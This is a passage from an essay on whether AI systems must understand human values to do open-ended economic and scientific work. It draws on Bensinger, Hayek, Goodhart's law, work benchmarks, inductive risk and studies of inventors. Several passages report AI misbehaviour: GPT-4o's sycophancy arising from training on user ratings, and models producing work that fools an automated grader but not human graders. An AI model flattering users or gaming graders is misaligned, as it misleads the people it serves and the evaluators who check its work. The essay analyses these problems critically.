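Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith gave a serious reply in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). People learn evaluative words from a limited number of examples and then largely agree about new ones. This would be a mystery if the acts they call cruel had nothing in common that could be described without evaluative words. So there must be a pattern, perhaps an extremely complicated one, and anything that can detect it can apply the word. Neural networks are good at finding complicated patterns in examples.

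The reply seems right about what is possible. But a learner that doesn't see the point of a word may learn a pattern that fits every example so far and departs from human usage on new ones. Loosemore quotes a case from Yudkowsky in which a neural network learns to recognise happiness from a million pictures. If none of them shows a tiny molecular smiley face, nothing guarantees that the network will classify one correctly. A language model has much more evidence, because it has read people's explanations of happiness as well as examples of it. This extra knowledge makes the model more likely to apply the word to new cases as people would, and it is also the kind of knowledge that McDowell thought a competent speaker needs.

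### Knowing what people want and not caring

Even if a system must know what people value to do open-ended work well, that knowledge may not determine what it does. Rob Bensinger's essay *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care* (2013) grants that a superintelligence would know what people value, but denies that this settles how it would act. A wish-granting machine could perfectly understand the wish "I wish for my values to be fulfilled" and still pursue something else. Bensinger parodies the reassuring view that leaves out this possibility, according to which a machine too stupid to understand the wish is too stupid to be dangerous, and a machine that understands the wish will grant it.

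Bensinger's more distinctive point is that programmers have to give an AI its first goals while it is still too crude to understand an instruction such as "be friendly". By the time it can understand, it already has goals, and it will replace them only if those goals give it a reason to. The programmers can't ask the finished superintelligence how to specify its goals, because they need to know that before they build it.

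Language models have weakened this second point. They learn human concepts in detail during pretraining, before developers do most of the work of shaping their behaviour, so developers can refer to concepts the models already have. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has trained models partly on the models' own judgements of whether an answer fits a written list of principles. Programmers don't have to define friendliness in code for these systems, though in 2013 it was reasonable to assume they would.

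Even with this change, knowing what people value is different from caring about it. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* proposes building systems that follow instructions safely, a more modest aim than giving AI a complete set of human values. It argues that even for these systems, what matters most is the motivation to reject options for "rogue behavior". Understanding what people want doesn't supply that motivation. *Alignment Is Capability* is therefore persuasive about understanding, but it doesn't establish the broader claim in its title.

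### Prices as a substitute for understanding

There is also reason to doubt that useful work always requires knowing what people value. The best-known alternative is to rely on prices, as the economist Friedrich Hayek described in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). If a new use for tin appears somewhere in the world, or a source of tin disappears, the price rises. Manufacturers who use tin economise or switch to substitutes, and the suppliers of those substitutes adjust too. The tin goes to where people will pay most for it. Hardly anyone involved knows why it has become scarce, and nobody has to know that or understand the needs that the tin now serves.

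If thousands of firms can serve needs that they don't understand, an AI system might be able to do so too. The system that noticed small dialysis machines selling well and made a smaller one relied on this mechanism. If patients buy their own machines, know what they are buying and can choose between several makers, following sales could lead the system to much the same product as a careful study of their lives. Much ordinary economic work seems to be like this.

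In Hayek's example, however, prices carry information only because buyers know their own needs and circumstances. A hospital manager who pays more for a quieter machine knows something about patients' sleep, and the price reflects some of that knowledge. Hayek thought that this local knowledge was essential and that no central planner could collect it. His argument shows that an individual producer can do without understanding what people value, as long as buyers understand it and their choices reach the producer.

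### Where proxies fail

Some effects of economic activity have no price. For example, a factory that pollutes a river harms people who never bought its product. Economists call such harms externalities. A similar problem arises in health care when a clinic chooses the dialysis machine and an insurer pays for it, because sales then reflect the patient's wishes only as far as the clinic and the insurer do.

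New products pose a different problem because nobody has paid for them yet. We can't tell much from the price of a clinic session about how much patients would value treatment at home while they sleep. A system could make many versions and see what sells, as websites do when they show different page designs to different visitors, but that works only when a failed version costs almost nothing. A medical device takes years to develop and test, and a bad one can kill patients. Its developer has to predict what people will want, and past sales are a poor guide to demand for something unlike anything on the market. The case that economic work requires knowing what people value is strongest for such products, and studies of inventors offer evidence on where ideas for them come from.

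A proxy can also fail because people try to score well on it. In a 1975 discussion of monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. The popular version, known as Goodhart's law, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Heylighen gives the example of judging scientists by counting their publications. The count may once have partly reflected productivity, but scientists who need a high count can split one good paper into several thin ones.

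AI developers have run into the same problem with ratings. OpenAI trained its GPT-4o model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* traces the model's sycophancy to them. The flattery got so bad that OpenAI withdrew an update. A thumbs-up was probably a fair sign that an answer had helped, until training pushed the model towards whatever earned one. Greater capability could make this worse, since a more capable system is better at finding answers that please people without helping them. If the system knew what users need, it could tell those answers from helpful ones, but the flattering answer would still earn more reward.

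### How graders judge open-ended work

Two benchmarks, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, measure how well AI systems do paid work of this kind. OpenAI introduced GDPval in 2025. Its tasks come from experienced professionals in 44 occupations and involve producing work such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals in the same occupation judge whether a model's work is better than, worse than or as good as a human expert's, without knowing which is which. Claude Opus 4.1 led the first results, winning or tying 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

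One of OpenAI's experiments is directly relevant to the first premise. When the researchers cut the prompts to less than half their length, GPT-5 did worse, which suggests that models struggle when a request leaves more unsaid. The missing details were things like where to find certain data, how to approach the problem and how to format the result, so the experiment shows that unstated context matters but provides little evidence about unstated values.

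The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, uses larger projects. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, its 240 projects come from freelancers on the platform Upwork, with a median price of $200 and a median of 11.5 hours of human work. They include architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. In one, the client wants a 3D model and realistic pictures of an existing engagement ring with a differently shaped stone. Three trained evaluators decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as satisfying the brief at least as well as what a paid professional delivered. The "automation rate" is the share of projects that pass.

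This rate has risen quickly. The best system managed 2.5% when the benchmark came out in 2025. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026) gives the November figures from Anthropic's own comparisons: 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

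Human graders remain important partly because of Goodhart's law. One client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model of the room was crude and malformed. A grader who looked only at the picture would have missed this. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it agreed with human graders about older models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human graders passed 6.25%. Training models to satisfy that judge would risk teaching them to produce more work that only looks good.

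A low score on these benchmarks is poor evidence that a model doesn't know what people value. When the Remote Labor Index began, 45.6% of failed projects were of poor, often amateurish quality, 35.7% were incomplete and 17.6% had technical faults such as corrupt files (some had several problems). Most of these look like failures of skill. GPT-5.2 scored 70.9% on GDPval but at most 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, though its knowledge of what people value was presumably the same on both.

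A high score is better evidence, though of something limited. Evaluators reject work that a client would find ugly or useless, so a model that passes often must have learned many standards that nobody wrote in the brief. But the client has already decided that the project is worth doing. Scale AI presents the "clear brief" and price that come with each project as an advantage, and they are an advantage for measuring skill. The index also leaves out projects that need direct contact with a client or evaluation over a long period, where a worker would have to find out what someone wants or face the consequences of misjudging it. Nobody asks the evaluators to consider people other than the client either, so a persuasive brochure for a harmful product could pass.

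The scores also can't distinguish understanding why clients want something from having learned what they tend to accept. A test could change a fact about the client without stating the consequences. For example, the brief for the engagement ring might mention that the wearer is a nurse. A designer who understands why people want rings they can wear every day would ask about a lower setting, because a high stone can tear medical gloves. A system that has only learned which rings look impressive would probably deliver the same ring as before. Tests in which models run simulated businesses come closer to showing what the models do with such knowledge.

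Similarly, a device can work perfectly and be of no use to anyone. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model designed three working electronic devices from scratch during testing. That is impressive engineering, but it doesn't show that the devices were worth having.

The research group Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Part of this work is gathering the context that a brief would otherwise supply. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average against Epoch's standards for human work. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported tests of six models, including the two newest, and none met the standard for an employee. These results fit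 the view that work gets harder for AI when less of what people want is written down, but they don't establish it, because a model that falls short may have misjudged what its colleagues needed or may have used its tools badly.

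## Does scientific work require a sense of what is worth finding out?

A scientific result can be correct but of no interest to anyone. A researcher could count the bricks in every building in Lyon and publish an accurate total without advancing anyone's understanding. Scientists mostly avoid such work because they have some idea of what is worth finding out. If a system could do excellent science without any such idea, that would be good evidence that capability and value understanding can separate.

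Values may enter science when people choose which problem to work on, decide how much evidence is enough to accept an answer, and judge which answers matter. Philosophers have argued mostly about how much evidence is enough. *Objectivity, value-free science, and inductive risk* (Hoyningen-Huene, 2023) describes the traditional ideal of value-free science, which lets moral and social values influence the choice of topic but not the assessment of evidence. The choice of topic probably matters more for AI, but the argument about evidence is more precise.

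### How much evidence is enough?

The philosopher Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists can't keep ethics out of their treatment of evidence. Part of their job is to accept or reject hypotheses, and no hypothesis is ever completely verified. Accepting one therefore means deciding that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People want to be surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had insisted on being, before the first atomic explosion, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

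A little decision theory makes the argument precise. Let p be the probability that a claim is true, given the evidence. Let A be the cost of accepting the claim if it is false, and R the cost of rejecting it if it is true, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Accepting the claim then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × A, and rejecting it has an expected cost of p × R. Accepting is the cheaper choice when

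p > A / (A + R)

Suppose the dialysis company wants to know whether a new plastic tube is safe for patients' blood. Approving a toxic tube would do 9 units of harm. Rejecting a safe one would do only 1, because the company could keep using the old tube. The threshold for accepting that the tube is safe is therefore 9 / (9 + 1), or 0.9. Suppose also that a sensor suggests a machine is leaking blood. Stopping the machine for a false alarm would do 1 unit of harm and ignoring a real leak would do 9, so the threshold for accepting that there is a leak is 0.1. A probability of 0.6 would be enough to stop the machine but not to approve the tube.

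So the evidence alone doesn't determine whether to accept a claim. But a system needs only two numbers to apply the rule, and people could supply them. It could require a probability of 0.9 for the tube without understanding why being poisoned matters to patients. If Rudner's argument is sound, it shows that somebody's values have to enter the process, but not that whoever assesses the evidence has to understand those values.

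Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses rather than accept or reject them, and leave the decisions to the people who will act on those probabilities. His reason was that one hypothesis can have many uses. For example, the probability that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus might be high enough to give it to pet monkeys but too low to give it to children. Declaring the batch safe or unsafe would then fail either the doctor or the vet. If the scientist instead reports a probability of 0.95, each of them can apply their own threshold. Reporting probabilities is even more important for a law of nature, because people may rely on it for countless purposes, and an error would do more harm in some than in others.

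Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.95 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.95, so the same question comes up again. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, but he admitted that his view required a satisfactory theory of probability and looked little like ordinary science. For example, books on electrodynamics list Maxwell's equations as laws without giving their degree of confirmation.

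In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) gives Jeffrey a better answer by arguing that scientists make risky choices long before they have a probability to report. One of her cases is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical dosed rats with dioxin, an industrial pollutant, for two years and looked for tumours. Pathologists evaluated the same slides of rat liver in 1978, 1980 and 1990 and got different tumour counts each time. In 1990 the seven pathologists disagreed so much that they resorted to majority votes.

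Much depends on how a pathologist classifies borderline slides. Calling them all cancerous could make dioxin look more dangerous than it is and lead to needless costs for industry, while calling them all harmless could lead regulators to allow too much dioxin. Hiding each rat's dose from the pathologists would help, but visible damage gave away the livers from the two higher-dose groups. Researchers also have to choose the size of the study. With only 50 female rats at each dose, a dose that gave cancer to one extra rat in a hundred would seem to have no effect, but larger studies are expensive. Even a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million.

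Regulators who receive only the final figures can't apply their own values to these choices, because they never see the choices. Steele similarly argues, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, that scientists who advise policymakers have to make value judgements for deep-seated practical reasons.

An AI system could probably follow Jeffrey's advice further than a human laboratory can. It could give every borderline slide a probability of being cancerous and carry thousands of these probabilities through to the final estimate. It would still have to decide which slides to re-examine and which assumptions to test, and nobody could specify in advance how bad an error would be in each of those decisions. To decide well without supervision, it would need to know a fair amount about what people value, at least about which mistakes they would mind most.

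### Searching without a list of problems

The choice of problem is harder to reduce to a pair of costs. AI researchers met this difficulty when they tried to build agents that learn new skills indefinitely. A rich environment contains infinitely many possible tasks, and most are either far too hard for the agent or already easy. One remedy is to have the agent practise tasks on which its success rate is changing, since that suggests it is learning. But an agent can go on learning trivial things forever. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that gets stuck rearranging silverware in slightly new ways. Earlier researchers had tried to define novelty with formulas, but an agent could score well on these by producing superficial variations, which is an example of Goodhart's law.

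OMNI instead used a language model to predict what people would find interesting, on the theory that people constantly write about what interests and bores them. One experiment used Crafter, a two-dimensional version of the video game Minecraft. The researchers counted 15 of the game's tasks, such as making a stone pickaxe, as interesting. They added 90 boring tasks that differed only in quantity, such as collecting seven pieces of wood instead of one, and 1,023 tasks at which the agent would always fail. The system gave the agent more practice at tasks on which its success rate was changing. Based on what the agent could already do, GPT-3 predicted which other tasks were interesting, and the system divided the weight of the boring ones by 1,000.

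An agent that practised tasks at random learned 4 of the 105 learnable tasks. An agent guided only by its learning progress learned 55, including 9 of the 15 interesting ones. An agent that also used GPT-3's judgements of which tasks were interesting learned 82, including 14 of the interesting ones. It therefore learned more of the boring tasks as well.

GPT-3 mainly had to recognise repetition, which is only a small part of knowing what is worth doing. The method also worked when the boring tasks were combinations or rewordings of the interesting ones. In a simulated kitchen, GPT-4 invented new tasks instead of choosing from a list. A follow-up, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), added a check in which a model compares each new task with the most similar earlier ones and judges whether it is new in an interesting way.

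These experiments suggest that open-ended search needs some standard for what is interesting, and that human writing is a convenient source of one. They don't suggest that a skilled system must have that standard itself. The agent in Crafter got better at making pickaxes because a separate program chose its exercises, and the agent itself had no standard for which ones were worthwhile.

### Training models in scientific taste

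Scientists often call the ability to pick good problems and promising approaches "research taste". Several groups have recently tried to teach it to language models or to measure how much of it the models have.

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, rewarded models for picking the more cited of two papers from the same field and period, using 720,341 such pairs. Training raised their best model's accuracy from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above GPT-5.4's 81.6%. The model did about as well on papers from 2025, after its training data ended. A version trained only on computer science papers also improved at judging mathematics and physics papers.

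The researchers then used a smaller judge of this kind to train another model to propose follow-up research. The model generated several ideas at a time, the judge compared them in pairs, and the ideas that won most often received the most reward. Three strong language models preferred the trained model's ideas to those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time. In *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained an idea generator in a similar way and also found that its ideas had higher estimated impact.

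Predicting citations across fields is a real ability, but it only requires knowing what other scientists will take up. A cheap way to prevent infections in home dialysis might earn few citations yet spare thousands of patients a hospital stay. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that citations are an imperfect signal and that nobody carried out the proposed research to test the ideas. Their model has learned something about what scientists value, which is value knowledge, but the tests don't show whether it understands why they value it.

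*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) tested eight models without using citations. In each comparison, the models saw the goal and results of a recent machine-learning paper and two possible next steps, one recommended in that paper and one taken from a similar paper. Each model saw every pair in both orders. The models chose the recommended step both times in 45.0% to 67.5% of 80 comparisons, while random guessing would give 25%. In a small pilot, people chose it 61.1% of the time, but they saw each pair in only one order, so the results aren't directly comparable. The recommended step may not have been the better one, so disagreeing with it is weak evidence of bad taste.

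Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, compared six models with whole research communities in four areas of computer science. They gave the models access to papers from 2025 and earlier, collected more than 90,000 research proposals, and checked how well these matched what people in those areas published in 2026. On average, the proposals matched the ideas in the human papers only 18% as well as those papers matched one another's. The models were better at finding a direction than at deciding how to pursue it. For example, in automated research, DeepSeek-V4-Flash could cover most of the tasks and methods that people worked on, but its proposals almost never matched their concrete approaches.

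Resemblance to human papers is a doubtful measure of a model's taste. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas of the six models, yet expert reviewers rated its proposals lowest. A brilliant idea that nobody else had in 2026 would also count as a failure to match. Zhong and colleagues therefore asked eleven reviewers to score 192 proposals and papers without knowing which were which. On a 100-point scale, the human papers scored 4 points higher on presentation and 20 points higher on expected success. The gap in expected success was 15 points among documents whose ideas had a match in the other group and 26 points among those without one. Most of the unmatched proposals therefore seem to have been weaker ideas rather than good ones that researchers had overlooked.

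None of the six was among the strongest models of 2026, so the best ones may do better. Still, these six seem to know roughly what a research community cares about. Their main weakness is judgement about what will work, which is closer to a lack of skill than a lack of knowledge about values.

### The mathematics of autumn 2026

OpenAI's mathematics model was skilled, but people had chosen its problems. OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt (Zvi Mowshowitz, *New Math from OpenAI*, 2026). In October 2026, the company published 722 manuscripts by the model, which was unreleased (Constantin, *OpenAI maths release*, 2026). They fall into 372 families of related results. Most took an average of about three hours of the computation behind ChatGPT Pro (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*). About 45% of the papers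 came with proofs that a computer can check (Xena Project, *...and the proof is checked in Lean*, 2026).

These results show that a system can do extraordinary intellectual work without having to decide what is worth doing. Mathematicians had posed the problems, and a model can prove a conjecture without knowing why anyone cares about it. An open problem works a little like a price in Hayek's account, where a manufacturer can respond to the price of tin without knowing why tin is scarce. Rudner's question about evidence also matters little here, because almost no risk of error remains once a computer has checked a proof, provided that the formal statement means what the mathematicians intended.

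However, a conjecture's statement already determines what would count as success, so proving it is not an open-ended task. The results therefore don't show that a system could run a research programme with no sense of what matters. They also don't show that this model lacks such a sense, since OpenAI mostly didn't ask it to choose what to work on. The model had to decide which intermediate results to try, but it could judge those by whether they helped to complete the proof, much as AlphaZero judges a chess move by whether it helps to win.

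Somebody also has to decide which of the 722 manuscripts matter, because a proof checker accepts a correct but pointless theorem as readily as a deep one. A better test of whether a model can tell what is worth proving would be to give it the same computing power but no list of problems, and let it choose what is most worth proving. Mathematicians would then compare its results with human work without knowing which was which.

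AI models can propose research problems, and reviewers rated some of the proposals in IdeaTaste above published papers, but none of the studies cited here shows a system that reliably finds important problems without people telling it where to look. Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (April 2025) described the use of AI to develop questions as well as methods. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, discusses two more recent systems, Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin, which generate hypotheses and analyse data. Robin found a possible treatment for the dry form of macular degeneration, an eye disease that leaves many people blind. Its choice of hypothesis was impressive, but people already knew that preventing blindness was important. Trehan and Chopra write that humans still choose the problems that such systems work on.

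### More ideas than anyone can test

The ability to choose well among ideas is becoming more valuable as ideas get easier to produce. If AI makes hypotheses easy to generate, the bottleneck in research will probably move to later stages, such as testing and checking. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) treats validating AI-generated ideas as the biggest question that AI agents raise for policymakers and science funders.

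Scientists can't test everything. A computer can check many mathematical proofs quickly, but a dialysis trial needs patients, nurses and months of waiting. Whoever sets the order of studies decides what science finds out first. If many laboratories used the same AI model to set that order, they might all study the same topics.

Suppose the dialysis company's system proposes 500 explanations for infections among home patients, and the laboratory can test ten. A system trained to predict citations might rank an unusual molecular mechanism first. An experienced nurse might start with how patients clean their hands and whether they can read the machine's instructions. The better list depends on whether the company wants to interest biologists or keep its patients out of hospital.

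## Do inventors' backgrounds and beliefs decide what gets invented?

A nurse and a molecular biologist can be equally good at their jobs and still disagree about which explanation for dialysis infections to test first. Economists have likewise found that inventors of similar ability tend to invent for different customers, depending partly on who they are, whom they have met and what they believe.

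This matters for AI because invention is a good example of open-ended work. If ability were enough for inventors to recognize which needs matter, equally able inventors in the same field should serve much the same needs whatever their background. If they don't, something other than ability must affect what they work on. They may be unfamiliar with a need, which is a gap in value knowledge or understanding. Or they may know about it but prefer to work on something else, which is closer to a difference in value motivation.

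Jaravel (2025), in *Innovation's Unseen Frontier*, uses two cases to illustrate his view that innovators often work on problems they have faced themselves. In the late nineteenth century Josephine Cochrane, a wealthy American, invented a dishwasher because her household staff kept damaging her fine china. More recently Christopher Gray, whose single mother had struggled for money, created an app that helps students find scholarships. Cochrane and Gray each knew the problem at first hand and had a reason to care about it, so these cases, like most anecdotes, don't separate the effect of familiarity from that of priorities.

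### Why needs are hard to pass on

We might expect familiarity to matter partly because people can't easily tell an inventor everything about their needs. The innovation researcher Eric von Hippel calls information "sticky" when it is costly to acquire, transfer and use in a new place. His main example in *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving* (1994) is information used in technical problem solving. If only one place has the sticky information that a problem requires, people will tend to solve the problem there, other things being equal.

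Information about needs is often sticky, meaning that it is expensive to transfer. A dialysis patient may keep a torch by the bed because she can't read the machine's display at night. She might never mention this in a survey, because it has become routine. An engineer could find out by spending a night in her home, but doing that for hundreds of patients would be expensive. Von Hippel says in *Collected Papers of Eric von Hippel* that users know much more about their needs than producers do, and that manufacturers can't economically acquire this knowledge when it is sticky. A manufacturer can learn from prices, as in Hayek's account, that customers will pay more for a rival machine, but not that the display is the reason.

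If von Hippel is right, inventors would tend to serve people like themselves even if they cared equally about everyone, because they can easily learn what those people need.

### Founders and their customers

Einiö, Feng and Jaravel (2023), in *Social Push and the Direction of Innovation*, looked for this pattern across much of the economy. For phone apps, they used a research company's monthly records of app use by about ten thousand Americans from 2017 to 2019. They matched the apps to a database of start-up founders and found 3,380 from companies with venture capital. On average, women accounted for 54% of the time people spent on an app. The share was 9.2 percentage points higher when all the founders were women than when all were men. Among apps in the same category, such as photography, the difference was 8.2 points. Most of the difference came from apps with more than 90% or less than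 10% female use.

They found similar patterns in groceries and other packaged goods. Households headed by women accounted for about 26% of sales on average, and their share was 4.7 percentage points higher at start-ups founded by women. Controlling for prices made little difference. Older founders had somewhat older customers. American entrepreneurs from the richest fifth of families worked in industries where the share of sales going to high-income households was about 4% larger than in the industries of those from the poorest fifth. This comparison rests on only 275 Americans, but much larger Finnish records gave a similar result.

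These differences are modest. The app figures imply that women still accounted for slightly more than half of the use of apps with only male founders. The differences are also correlations, and a founder might know what people like her want, care more about them, or find it easier to sell to them. Investors seem to matter too. Apps from companies whose venture capitalists were all women had about 16 points more female use than apps from companies whose venture capitalists were all men. Investors choose what to fund but seldom design it, so this hints that priorities matter. However, the estimate is imprecise, and a good investor also has to recognise a need, so knowledge could explain some of the difference.

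### What Finnish students learned from their classmates

Einiö and colleagues tested whether contact with other people changes what someone goes on to do, using Finnish records of vocational and university students who started their courses between 1999 and 2013. Their sample contained 51,186 people who later became entrepreneurs. The researchers compared students who entered the same programme at the same school in different years, since one year's class might happen to contain more women, or more people from poor families, than the next. Comparing students from different courses would have been misleading, because someone who chooses nursing probably differs from someone who chooses engineering. The researchers also allowed for anything that affected a whole school in a given year.

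This works only if the differences between years are close to random. As a check, the researchers used each student's background before the course to predict which industry they would enter. The make-up of the class was unrelated to these predictions, as expected if chance decided who studied with whom.

Men who had studied with more women later ran businesses in industries that sold more to women. A 34-percentage-point increase in the share of women in a man's class raised the share of his industry's sales going to women by 0.64 percentage points. The effect was not detectable among female entrepreneurs, or among men and women combined. Similarly, students from richer families who had poorer classmates later moved towards industries serving poorer customers, but classmates' income made no clear difference to students from poorer families.

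Einiö and colleagues suggest that women already know a lot about men's tastes, and poorer people about richer people's, because they encounter those tastes in the media and in business. Men and people from rich families have more to learn. This favours familiarity as an explanation, since there is no obvious reason why friendship with classmates should change priorities in only one direction. But friendship can change both what people know and what they care about. A man who hears a classmate describe a badly designed breast pump learns about the problem and may also start to think it worth solving.

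The same increase in the share of female classmates went with a fall in male entrepreneurs' income of about €975 a year, or 3.5%, though the evidence for any fall is weak. Their income should have risen if contact with women had mainly revealed profitable gaps in the market. Having classmates from richer or poorer families had no detectable effect on income. Einiö and colleagues conclude that the change in direction came from motivation and ideas rather than profit. This seems reasonable, but an inventor can learn about a real need that is no more profitable to meet than the alternatives, so the result doesn't rule out familiarity as an explanation.

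The study had data only on the industry each person entered, and it used American spending data to infer who that industry's customers were. The effect on men is also small in absolute terms. Taken at face value, it means differences in classmates explain about 27% of the gap between male and female entrepreneurs in how much their industries sell to women. Einiö, Feng and Jaravel (2025) again estimate about a quarter in *Social Exposure, Innovator-Consumer Homophily, and Inequality* ("homophily" is the tendency of like to go with like).

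### A model of what this costs

The 2023 paper also models an economy in which inventors favour people like themselves and some groups rarely become inventors. In the model, inventors create new products in one of two sectors, one preferred by men and the other by women. Talent for inventing is equally common in both groups, but all men get the chance to consider a career in innovation and only 11% of women do. People who get that chance have a 72.5% probability of seeing opportunities in the sector their own group prefers. They then invent there if they expect it to pay better than ordinary work.

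People are better off when the sector they prefer offers more variety, so a lack of products for women raises women's cost of living. If N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of products in the sectors that men and women prefer, women's cost of living divided by men's is

(N₁ / N₂)^(0.24 / (ε − 1))

Here 0.24 measures how different men's and women's spending is, and ε measures how readily people swap one product for another. Einiö and colleagues set ε at 1.9. In the model, women's cost of living is then 18.7% higher than men's, which implies that men's preferred sector has about 1.9 times as many products as women's. If all women had the chance to become inventors, the cost-of-living gap would fall to 0.5%, and annual productivity growth would rise from 2% to 3.44%.

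These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. The initial gap is 57.5% with ε at 1.34 and 10.9% with ε at 2.5. The predicted growth is uncertain too. *Social Push and the Direction of Innovation* (Einio, Feng and Jaravel, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, predicted that growth would double to 4%. If the obstacle for women is lower pay for inventing rather than never considering it, and their inventions are just as productive, removing the obstacle adds only 0.38 percentage points, because the most talented women become inventors despite the lower pay.

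The growth estimate is also weak evidence about the role of knowledge of needs, because almost all the extra growth comes from adding talented people. When the researchers removed inventors' tendency to favour their own group but kept women's limited access to innovation, growth rose only from 2% to 2.03%. There is good evidence that such talent goes to waste. Jaravel reports that among American children who scored in the top tenth in maths at about age eight, those from the richest fifth of families were more than twice as likely as the others to become inventors. The cost-of-living result is more relevant to AI systems, though, because it concerns whose needs inventors serve. The researchers assumed that inventors favour their own group and calculated the consequences, so their model isn't independent evidence that inventors do this.

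### Women's patents and women's health

Medicine is a good place to look for inventors' backgrounds influencing what they invent, because some diseases affect only or mainly one sex. Koning, Samila and Ferguson (2021) analysed the text of all US biomedical patents filed from 1976 to 2010, more than 440,000 in total. Patents from all-female teams were 35% more likely than those from all-male teams to focus on women's health. According to McGill University's *Patently harmful* (2021), the researchers calculated that equal representation of men and women among inventors would have led to about 6,500 more inventions focused on women.

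*Female Inventors and Inventions* (Koning, Samila and Ferguson, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, describes the method in detail. The researchers ran the start of each patent through US National Library of Medicine software designed to index medical research, which suggested subject labels, including "Female" and "Male". They inferred inventors' gender from their names and left it blank unless a name belonged to one gender at least 95% of the time. Over the period, the share of patents with a female focus rose from roughly 9.5% to 13.5%. Because these shares are low, a 35% difference in likelihood is only a few percentage points, but that is still a lot of inventions across hundreds of thousands of patents.

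Women work more often in fields such as gynaecology, but this explains only part of the pattern, which also appears within narrow areas of invention. IESE Insight's *Patently underrepresented* gives eye surgery as an example of where a female inventor may notice an opportunity to help women. According to McGill University, female inventors are also more likely to check whether a drug has worse side effects in women than in men. Noticing such things seems to come from familiarity, and the 2019 paper attributes the link mainly to differences in awareness of diseases and exposure to them. It also stresses that few researchers fully control what they work on.

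Koning, Samila and Ferguson (2020), in *Inventor Gender and the Direction of Invention*, compared areas of research while allowing for differences between diseases and technologies and for changes in each over time. A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of female inventors went with a rise of 1.2 points in the share of patents focused on women, but only when the women led the teams, not when they had supporting roles. So having someone on the team who may know about a need seems not to be enough if someone else chooses the problem. Leaders might ignore a colleague's suggestion because they don't understand the need or because they don't think it's important, and patent records don't show which.

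Ignorance is a poor explanation in some cases. According to the 2019 paper, Japan's government fast-tracked the approval of Viagra in 1999, while modern low-dose contraceptive pills had been awaiting approval for more than a decade. Officials almost certainly knew what contraceptives were for.

These studies are observational, and the estimate of 6,500 missing inventions assumes that the women who did not become inventors would have made choices like those of the women who did. They might not have, because the women who overcame the barriers may have been unusual.

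### Democrats, Republicans and what they patent

Political beliefs offer a better way to separate inventors' priorities from their familiarity with a problem, because a Democratic engineer and a Republican engineer may have the same first-hand experience of hot summers but disagree about whether climate change is urgent. *Polarized Technologies* (Dossi and Morando, 2026) linked US patents granted from 2001 to 2023 to voter registers in Florida, New Jersey, New York and Pennsylvania. The resulting sample had 95,600 inventors, 36% of them Democrats and 35% Republicans. The study then searched the patents for language about climate change, women's health or weapons.

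Democratic inventors were 31% more likely than Republican inventors to have patented a climate technology, 35% more likely to have patented one for women's health, and 39% less likely to have patented a weapon-related one. These comparisons control for county, age, gender, broad technical field and the years in which an inventor received patents. Such patents are rare, so the absolute differences are small. About 1.1% of Republican inventors had a climate patent, and the rate for Democrats was about a third of a percentage point higher. The three kinds of technology together make up about 1.5% of US patents, and the researchers chose them because the parties disagree strongly about the underlying issues.

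Dossi and Morando checked whether differences in skill could explain the gaps. The gaps were similar among inventors with highly cited patents and those with less cited ones, and they remained within narrow technical classes. Party differences were much smaller in other technologies that the same inventors had patented, which presumably required similar training. If ability determined what inventors worked on, people with such similar skills should not differ by party in what they invent.

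Where inventors work explains part of the pattern. Among inventors at the same organisation, the gaps were about 40% smaller for climate and weapons, and there was no clear gap for women's health. Some inventors evidently choose, or get hired by, organisations that share their priorities. Beliefs can still affect what gets invented this way, but inventors' choices within an organisation account for only part of the difference.

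To explain the rest, Dossi and Morando describe the value of a technology j to an inventor i as

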